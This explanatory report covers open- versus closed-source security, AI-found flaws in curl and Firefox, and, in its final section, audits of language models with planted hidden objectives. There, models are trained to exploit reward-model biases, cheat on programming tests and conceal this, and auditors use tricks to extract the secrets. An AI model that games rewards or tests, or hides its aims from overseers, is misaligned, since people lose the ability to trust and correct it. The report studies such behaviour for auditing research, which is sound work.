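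VulnCheck's numbers are higher because it counts every flaw it added to its catalogue of attacked flaws during the period, even older ones. It added nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws linked to AI, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be between 0.7% and 2.2%, so it is too early to say that flaws found by AI are exactly as attractive to attackers as others.

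A steady share of a growing total still means more attacks. But VulnCheck found that about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before. The rise in published flaws therefore overstates the increase in danger to users, at least up to the summer.

These figures also can't settle whether open or closed code is more secure. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added were in programs for managing websites. The best known of these programs, WordPress, is open source, but it also runs a very large number of sites, so attackers would have good reason to study it even without the source.

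### Why opening the source might make no difference

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) first set out the result that readable source helps attackers and defenders equally, which follows from the way testing leaves fewer bugs to find. This result gives a reason to expect no difference between open and closed code in the long run.

In the model, a bug survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*Et*), where its rate *E* is the chance that one hour of testing hits it. A bug with a rate of 1/10 takes about ten hours to find, and one with a rate of 1/1,000 takes about a thousand. Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested program the number of bugs at each rate is *K*/*E*, where *K* is a constant. In that case, as many bugs take between 100 and 1,000 hours to find as take between 1,000 and 10,000.

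To work out how often somebody will hit a bug after *t* hours of testing, multiply each bug's rate by its chance of having survived, and add up the results for all the bugs:

∫ *E* × (*K*/*E*) × e^(−*Et*) d*E* = *K* ∫ e^(−*Et*) d*E* = *K*/*t*

If hiding the source makes every bug λ times harder to find for everyone, each rate *E* becomes *E*/λ:

∫ (*E*/λ) × (*K*/*E*) × e^(−*Et*/λ) d*E* = (*K*/λ) × (λ/*t*) = *K*/*t*

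The division by λ comes from the slower attackers, and the multiplication by λ from the extra bugs that slower testers left behind.

Suppose *K* is 10, testers have spent 10,000 hours on the program, and λ is 5. The average time an attacker needs to find a bug is then:

| | Attackers can read the source | Attackers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Testers could read the source | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
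| Testers could not | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |

Anderson argues that a vendor of closed software doesn't get the 5,000 hours, even though its own staff can read the source and attackers can't. Only dozens of its testers have the source, while tens of thousands of outside users try the program without it before its final release. Suppose the staff put in 100,000 hours and the outsiders 10 million. Without the source, the outsiders' hours count for only a fifth as much, or 2 million, so the total is 2.1 million. Attackers also take five times as long, so the program is as hard to attack as an open one with 10.5 million hours of testing. That is 4% more than the 10.1 million hours it would have had if everyone had been able to read the source.

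This calculation treats an hour of ordinary use as an hour of testing, which is reasonable for ordinary bugs but not for security flaws, because normal use seldom triggers them. If only the staff's hours count, the vendor regains its fivefold advantage. An open project with equally hard-working staff can match it only if skilled outsiders spend more than four times as many hours looking for flaws as the staff do. Under this model, publishing the source helps defenders when enough capable people read it, and otherwise mainly helps attackers.

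### Where the balance tips

In the model, open and closed code can differ in security only if one of its assumptions fails, and several commonly do:

- **Bugs are independent of each other.** Banks used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
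- **People search at random.** Most bugs are in recently added code, and an attacker who has the source can see which code is new.
- **Vendors repair bugs at once.** Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.
- **The attackers stay the same.** When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable energy into breaking the system.
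- **Both kinds of code start out equally good.** Programmers may take more care when they know that strangers will read their work.
- **The program stops changing.** New features bring new bugs, so a vendor that adds code faster than its competitors can lose whatever it gains from testing.

Anderson also described an imbalance between attackers and defenders that exists whether the source is open or closed. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can use any one of them, and finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and so has about a one in a thousand chance of having fixed the attacker's. Opening the source speeds up both of them but doesn't change those odds.

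### Seventeen packages compared

The most careful direct comparison, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011), examined 17 widely used software packages, eight open and nine closed, and paired them by purpose where possible, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer. It covered flaws published up to January 2009 and patches up to the end of February.

Published flaws were somewhat more severe in the closed packages, with a typical severity of 6.8 out of 10 compared with 5.7 in the open ones. A larger share of the closed packages' flaws were also highly severe (46% compared with 30%). Neither gap was statistically significant. If the two kinds of package did not differ, chance would produce a gap as large as the first about 11% of the time, and one as large as the second about 6% of the time. Schryen concluded that openness is not the main influence on security, but with only 17 packages,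 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A simple count of published flaws can mislead because it doesn't show how many were patched. Firefox 2 had 167 published flaws and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, but Schryen could find no patch for 49 of Internet Explorer's flaws, compared with 34 of Firefox's.

The typical closed package had no patch for 30.4% of its published flaws, compared with 17.6% for the typical open one. The closed figure mostly reflects Microsoft, which made six of the nine closed packages. Microsoft had left two thirds of Internet Explorer's published flaws unpatched but only 4% of those in its Office programs, and it tended to fix severe flaws first. Apple's operating system and Oracle's database, both closed, had 6.7% and 12.7% unpatched, less than the typical open package. Schryen reasonably concluded that a vendor's own policy matters more than whether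 its code is open. He also suggested that openness may prevent extremely bad patching, because no open package had a share of unpatched flaws close to Internet Explorer's.

Sam Ransbotham found a disadvantage for open code when he analysed two years of attack records, containing 400 million alerts, from 960 customers of a security company. According to LinuxInsider, attackers were more likely to try flaws in open source programs, started sooner and made more attempts. One would expect this if reading the source makes it quicker to build an attack once a flaw is public. A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave replied that a single heavily attacked WordPress bug could have skewed the whole result. The critic also noted that Microsoft releases many patches together, so attackers need to build an attack on only one of the flaws, whereas open projects tend to release repairs one at a time.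 Both objections are serious, and the second suggests that how vendors release patches may explain part of the difference.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025), a larger recent study, covers 31,267 reports of flaws in open source packages from 2017 to January 2025, but no closed software. Reports grew by an average of 98% a year and the number of packages by 25%, which the researchers took as a sign that security was getting worse. The reports can't show that without some measure of how many people were looking for flaws. In NPM, a popular collection of JavaScript packages, almost half of the reports concerned packages that somebody had deliberately made malicious, a different problem from mistakes in honest code.

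### When attackers can do without the source

Closed code is protected by how slowly outsiders can analyse the compiled program. Anderson's model represents this slowness as λ, and AI may be reducing it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier expected attackers to concentrate on open source first, because flaws are easier to find in source code. But he also believed that AI tools would soon be good enough to find flaws in a shipped product without the source code.

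If so, closed programs could become easier to attack for a while. In the bottom right of the table above, an attacker needs 1,000 hours against a closed program that outsiders have tested for years without the source. If a new tool suddenly lets attackers read the compiled program as easily as source code, the time falls to 200 hours, because the bugs that the slower testing missed are still there. The vendor can catch up by running the same tools on its own source, but it has to do so before the attackers, and customers then have to install the fixes. Schneier notes that much of the software in cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment has no security team to do this, and some of it cannot be updated.

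In early 2026, for example, an AI agent from Hacktron AI, an outside company, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's closed-source remote-access software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication, and that five more groups were using it within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to compare patches and successive versions of a product, which is often easier than finding a flaw from scratch. A vendor of closed-source software can't prevent this, because it has to give customers the patch.

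Closing a project's source to guard against AI-assisted attackers could protect only new code, since attackers can keep their copies of published versions and most of that code would carry over into the next release. Outsiders who had been reporting flaws would also lose access to the new code. Secrecy works better for software that never leaves its owner's machines. Schneier makes this point about programs that an AI writes for a single organisation, because an outside attacker generally has no source or compiled code to analyse.

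## curl and Firefox: whether audited code runs out of flaws

Public code has long had too few capable readers. This changed for well-known projects in 2026, because AI models can now read source code and report flaws for a small fraction of what an expert costs. If Schneier was right that public code loses its flaws once people really examine it, those projects should be starting to run out of them.

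Firefox and curl are two well-recorded cases of audited open source code. Mozilla employs a security team for Firefox, its browser. The download tool curl has only a small group of maintainers, although Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it has 30 billion installations.

### Mozilla's argument

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* made the optimistic case. It argued that until then, neither software makers nor attackers had won. A browser has too much code for defenders to check thoroughly, while an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed. Fuzzers test some parts of the code much better than others. The best human researchers find flaws that fuzzers miss, by reasoning through the source, but there are few such researchers. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw and be fairly confident that the defenders had not found it first.

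That advantage disappears if AI makes every such flaw easy to find. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model couldn't, nor any flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. Some commentators expect future models to discover new kinds of flaw that people can't understand, which would give defenders more to fix. Mozilla doubts this because programmers built Firefox in modules so that people could work out whether each one is correct. It concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders can now expect to find them all.

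Every program has a finite number of flaws, so the important question is whether defenders can find them all. Mozilla's evidence that they can is weaker than it looks, because it compares the flaws that people find with the flaws that the model finds and leaves out any that neither can find. The two groups could match perfectly while many flaws remained. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found in 2026 had gone unfound for 27 years, and any such comparison made during that time would have missed it.

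Programs also keep changing, and Mozilla warned in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code could become too complex for people to understand. Flaws could then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla called it essential to keep code comprehensible to humans. The argument therefore still depends on code that people can follow, even though machines now do much of the reading.

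### What the Firefox figures count

Mozilla first searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and repaired 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Soon afterwards it searched again with an early version of Mythos Preview and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many. The first count was therefore a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

Two counts from the autumn of Firefox flaws found with OpenAI's tools seem to conflict. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, contained 167 security fixes, and the headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits all of them to OpenAI's tools. In early November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) put the number found by one OpenAI model at 81.

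The 167 counts every security fix in a single release, whoever found the flaw, while the 81 counts the flaws GPT-6 Cyber had found since April, across several releases. TecStudio's headline can't be entirely right, because Firefox 159 also fixed a flaw reported by researchers at Epoch AI (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

The drop from 271 flaws in April to 167 in October also doesn't show that Firefox is running out of them. The 271 came from one search with one model and exclude anything other people reported. Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer, so each release contains the repairs from a shorter period. Still, Firefox needed well over a hundred security fixes in one release six months after the Mythos audit.

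Staff time is harder to distort than flaw totals by changing how flaws are counted. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic because AI is helping engineers fix flaws before attackers can use them. Fixes have also risen at Google's Chrome, reaching a record 429 in June.

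### Stenberg's test

In April, Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* proposed two signs that a project is running out of flaws. Newly found flaws should be getting younger, because people have already removed the old ones, and bug fixes of all kinds should be getting rarer. Neither had started to happen in curl. Stenberg concluded, "We are not close", but acknowledged that one project is very little evidence.

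The age of newly found flaws can help show whether fewer flaws remain. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws to a program every month, and people find and fix 5% of the existing flaws every month. The number of flaws will settle at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. Each flaw will last 20 months on average. If better tools raise the monthly share to 20%, the number will eventually settle at 50 and the average lifetime at 5 months. In both cases, the number of remaining flaws equals the number added each month times their average lifetime in months. So if newly found flaws are getting younger, and programmers haven't started adding flaws faster, fewer flaws are left.

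But the signs that flaws are running out appear late. In the first month with the better tools, people find 40 flaws instead of 10, and these are about as old as the ones found before because they come from the same stock of 200. A year later, the monthly number has fallen to about 12. Stenberg also asked whether the number of fixes might rise before it falls. The April result was therefore what one would expect early on even if curl was going to run out of flaws.

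The example is also too optimistic because it makes every flaw equally easy to find. In a real program, people find the easy ones first and the rest take much longer.

Stenberg's graph of ages would change slowly in any case, because it averages all the flaws ever found in curl. If a project had found 200 flaws with an average age of seven years, finding another 50 that were each one year old would lower the average only to 5.8 years. The average age of the flaws found each year would be a more sensitive measure.

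### One flaw in May, 18 in June

During 2025 the curl project received many worthless AI-generated reports. It stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. By spring the worthless reports had largely stopped, but accurate ones were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of reports described real flaws. In late April Stenberg (2026) predicted in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl might publish close to 50 flaws that year. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81.

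| curl release | Date in 2026 | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | end of April | at least 6 expected |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 pending on 28 August |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 |
| next release | due 9 December | 19 pending on 5 December |

Early in this run, curl looked almost free of flaws. On 11 May, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos, which Anthropic had described a month earlier as too dangerous to release, had found just one flaw in curl.

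The announcement prompted many other people to look for flaws in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that the June release fixed 18 flaws, then a record for curl, with four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. AISLE (2026), which had also searched OpenSSL, says that it found six of the 18, that another AI-based organisation found three, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

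One of AISLE's six was the oldest flaw anyone has reported in curl, dating from a version released in March 2001. Curl sometimes reuses an open connection to save time. It could do so even after a program had switched to a different certificate to identify itself to the server, so a request might go out under the old identity. Finding a 25-year-old flaw is discouraging by Stenberg's first sign.

### Two empty lists in August

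The maintainers spent July on other work instead of security reports. On 24 August, with three flaws waiting for the next release, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed none. AISLE then ran its own system on curl, and by the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from the company. Within days the maintainers had accepted six as flaws, all of low severity.

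Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, called the result "six to zero". Fort works for AISLE, but the comparison is better than most vendors' tests because Stenberg had published the zero results beforehand and curl's maintainers decided which reports were real. The comparison is uneven, though, because Mythos had already found a flaw in curl that year, and the zero results covered only the flaws that remained. Fort also doesn't report how much computing time each tool used.

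AISLE's audit continued past those six and eventually led to 24 CVE entries, 18 of which the project published in October. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 in about a year, more than any other person or group has found in curl.

On 15 September, three weeks after the empty lists, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported another flaw in curl, found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. Stenberg rated it high, the second most serious of curl's four levels. Only two other flaws had received that rating since 2021.

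The flaw affects programs that upload data to a malicious server. For each transfer, curl keeps a record in memory. An attack works like this:

1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer.
2. The program discards the record, but curl wrongly keeps a note of where in memory it was.
3. While closing down, curl receives more data from the server and happens to store it in the same place.
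4. curl follows the old note and treats the server's data as its own record. Part of that record tells curl which code to run next, so the server can now choose the code.

An attacker would also need an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular memory layout, which varies between systems. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a successful attack. The maintainers still published the next release two weeks early, on 14 October. It fixed 24 flaws, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, a weekly email.

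Between the day both lists were empty and 5 December, the project confirmed about 50 more flaws: seven in the last days before the September release, 24 in October and 19 for December. Some may be in code written since August. But when a tool stops finding flaws, there may still be many that it can't find.

### Forty-five claims in November

After the September discovery, curl's maintainers signed up for regular searches by Anthropic's scanner. On 5 November they received a report of 45 flaws, one of medium severity and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided about the 45:

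| Decision | Reports |
|---|---|
| Flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. It proposed a change that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a flaw. In the spring, 15% to 16% of reports had turned out to be flaws. The drop may mean that curl is running out of flaws, but the maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as one. Many recent reports describe strange combinations of curl's options that no real program is likely to use, and the project now classes more of these as ordinary bugs. A project can therefore reduce its count of new flaws partly by changing its definition. The stricter definition is sensible, though the maintainers admit that they don't know how most programs use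 curl.

The flow of reports is uneven. In late October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In one week of November only eight arrived, and the maintainers confirmed none as a flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Two weeks later the scanner sent another 25 findings, all rated low. The maintainers postponed them until after the December release, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

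Stenberg's second sign hasn't appeared either. The project made more than 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks that autumn. A different programming language would not have prevented most of curl's flaws. Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 confirmed by mid-November to memory mistakes that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented.

The evidence on severity is more encouraging. In his October talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) noted that new findings tend to be less serious. People searched curl much harder in 2026 than in any earlier year, yet by mid-October only one of the flaws they found had a high rating. As of June, SecurityWeek had found no public report of anyone successfully attacking a curl flaw. Quite possibly, curl has few serious flaws left and a great many trivial ones. But the serious flaw turned up after Mythos had already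 found nothing more.

### Estimating what two searches missed

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws remain in a program without waiting for people to find them. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one search finds *a* flaws, and a separate search of the same code finds *b* flaws, of which *c* are also on the first list. The second search has then found a share *c*/*a* of the flaws on the first list. If it is just as good at finding the others, it has found the same share of all *N* flaws in the program. So

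*b*/*N* = *c*/*a*, which gives *N* = *ab*/*c*

For example, if one tool finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the tools have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 should remain. If 24 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50. The tools would have found 46 of those, leaving about four.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Real searches tend to miss the same things. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each of two tools finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each tool lists 40 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. On average, the lists share 32 easy flaws and two hard ones, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 34, or about 106. The tools have found 86 different flaws, so the estimate suggests that about 20 remain,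 but the actual number is 164.

This is a real danger with AI tools because many people run the same models, and Stenberg lists duplicate reports as one of the results. Two people who use the same model will produce very similar lists, and the formula would then make curl look nearly free of flaws. Conversely, if one tool specialises in memory mistakes and another in mistakes about passwords and certificates, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

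The formula cannot be applied to curl's August results, because the maintainers had already repaired whatever Mythos and Codex Security found earlier, so AISLE could not find the same flaws again. With one list empty and no overlap, the formula also gives 0/0. A proper estimate would require running several tools separately on the same version of curl and comparing their full lists. The August results do show that the tools miss different flaws, since AISLE immediately found some that the other two had missed, so another kind of search would probably find more.

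### 5,087 reports and 629 repairs

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody repairs it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open source flaws that its models have found:

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
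| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some findings skipped a stage. Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers received, 1,862 had gone through the outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them unchecked. The outside firms had therefore confirmed about 4,100 findings that had not gone to maintainers, partly because nobody had the capacity to report them.

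About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. That share will rise, because many reports were recent and repairs take time. The count may also miss some patches, since Anthropic includes only those it knows about. Not all of the 37,966 candidates are flaws. The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but this includes duplicates of known flaws and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. curl's maintainers similarly found that most of the scanner's 45 reports described a real problem but few described a flaw. Even if only a tenth of the candidates were flaws by curl's standards, that would be about 3,800, six times the number patched.

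According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes between hours and days to assess, but the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. The AI-written reports are very long, and someone who knows the program has to work out whether the problem could ever matter. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write their own. Thirteen days after the 45 reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unrepaired.

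The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI search of a business program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each one, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as finding them. The company sells security tools, but the arithmetic is reasonable, and the estimate excludes repairs.

Mozilla could move paid engineers to this work, but the curl project has fewer options. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl's main maintainers as overloaded and close to the limit of what they could manage. On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help. More than 200 people contributed code to curl in 2026, a record, but the maintainers have to review what the newcomers send.

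Stenberg points out that any fix may introduce a new mistake. According to 何, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws found by AI could cause more system failures if companies handle them badly.

### What a public repair tells an attacker

Mozilla keeps descriptions of security bugs private until most users have updated, but attackers can read the repaired code before then. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested how much an attacker could learn from that code.

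They used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and gave it only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

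The researchers had spent more than $100,000 preparing the Firefox experiment, so a beginner could not simply have repeated it for $1,000. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, which all failed. They caution that those attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

Each attack on the most recent versions of Firefox had to combine a flaw that Mozilla had repaired in public with another that nobody had published. The unpublished flaw got around Firefox's remaining protections, and it was still there after months of AI audits. Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it.

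Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days.

The curl project has moved in the opposite direction for its less serious flaws. Under the October policy, a repair can be public for several weeks before the release that contains it. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time, so he keeps flaws rated high or critical private. Whenever curl announces flaws, many researchers give the repairs to AI models and ask them to find similar mistakes in nearby code. Stenberg hopes they will now do this before the release, while an incomplete repair can still be corrected.

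## Auditing a neural network for a planted flaw

The AI models that searched curl and Firefox had source code to read. An auditor of a neural network has no such text and has to work from the weights, the network's answers and, if the owner shares it, the training data. Researchers test how well this works much as they test code reviewers, by planting a flaw, telling the auditors nothing about it and seeing who finds it.

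Most of these tests use language models, the networks behind chatbots. The planted flaws are usually unwanted aims or habits, such as a secret political bias, and few resemble a missing length check.

### An invented study from Oxford

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had given a version of Claude a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

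The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores. A reward model can be wrong about what people want, and a language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers trained theirs to do this on purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method:

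1. The researchers invented a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, of 52 biases that all reward models share. According to the study, reward models like recipes that include chocolate and dislike advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on documents about the study.
2. They trained it to act on 47 of the biases when it answered users.
3. They trained it to conceal that it was doing so.

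The five remaining biases tested whether the model had learned only 47 habits or pursued high scores in general, in which case it would act on these five too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download. This version also exploited biases that the researchers had held back from the second stage.

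### Three teams out of four

Three of the teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits, while building the model had taken months.

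The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its result doesn't show which of them it needed. Later work suggests that the data mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended on access to the data. This is unsurprising, because the documents about the Oxford study nearly state the aim in plain English.

Conversation could also produce evidence. The researchers had trained the model to keep its secret in its own replies, but not in text it wrote in the user's name. When they made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this happened in 1.2% of attempts. Having the model continue a third-person account of an assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4%. Both tricks almost always failed on the Llama version, although nobody had trained it to resist them, so an auditor can't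 rely on either.

### What a sparse autoencoder shows

The teams with the weights could also inspect the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes a text. In the toy network that checked the length of a name, the activations for a 64-character name are 0.42, 0.39 and 0.53, one for each row. A large language model computes thousands of activations for every word at each of many layers, and a single activation seldom has a meaning a person could identify.

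The main tool for interpreting them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Its input is the list *x* that the model computes at one point in a text. Its output is a much longer list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₘ, nearly all of them zero. Each strength belongs to a feature, which has a fixed pattern *d* as long as *x*, and

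*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training makes the sum as close to *x* as it can while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Suppose the activations are (2, 2, 5) and there are only four features:

| Feature | Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Twice the first pattern plus the second gives (2, 2, 5). The autoencoder supplies the strength of each feature but doesn't name it. To name feature 2, a person or another AI model looks at the texts in which that feature is strongest. If those texts are all recipes containing chocolate, the label might be "chocolate in recipes".

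Such a label is a guess from examples, and the examples can mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that, in the original Llama, was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. In their version of Llama, it was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added pointless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. These were all biases from the invented study, and the feature was also active on the documents about that study. In their version it looks very much like the hidden aim, but someone labelling it in the original Llama would probably have written "technical language" and not examined it further. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

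A line of code is stronger evidence than a feature's label because the line is the rule itself. If the compiler translates it faithfully, the program applies the check `length > 64` to every name entered. A feature's label doesn't show what the network does with the feature, so researchers have to change the feature's strength and see whether the network's answers change. The sum of the features also only approximates the activations, so an auditor can't see anything for which the autoencoder has no feature.

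Those gaps matter in practice. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the Oxford documents and failed with one trained without them. So the tool may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

### Automated auditors

People can play the same auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent on it repeatedly, starting afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, tested an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use a sparse autoencoder. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was that it stuck with its first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

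Ten runs with a 13% chance of success each would include at least one success about 75% of the time. If the pool was that large, the agent in charge must often have had the right answer without recognising it. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may slightly overstate its performance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, on the same task. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the list from the English alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first to include the information the second needs. With this tool, agents could find the hidden aim without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

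The English explanations are much easier to read than features, but they often contain false details. For instance, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers recommend trusting general themes that recur over several words and checking everything else by other means.

Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data, a result that would be familiar to anyone who has audited a large program. The agents with all the data expected the problem to be in the later stages of training, so they mostly looked there.

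### Fifty-six models

One planted aim is a narrow basis for conclusions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama. One version quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations showing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these gives 56 models.

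The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It always had ordinary chat, and in most tests it had one further tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
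| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the network's internals. In the 2025 game, the only team without the weights failed, but that team also had no training data. No auditor in AuditBench had training data either, so the two results are compatible if the data made most of the difference in 2025.

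Tools that use activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders clearly helped with only one model, which argued against AI regulation. The auditor recognised this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that work from outside the model.

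In another case, the autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests. These were a good clue that the model cheated on tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. An auditor still has to work out what a clue means, as did the people who read OpenBSD's networking code.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected auditing success at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on descriptions of the behaviour with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors seem to do best when the model was trained on written descriptions of the flaw, which would rarely exist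 for a natural flaw.

### False alarms

AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses, so an auditor that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones every time would score 100%. This matters because the honesty adjustment often made models produce false confessions, and the auditor then wasted time on them.

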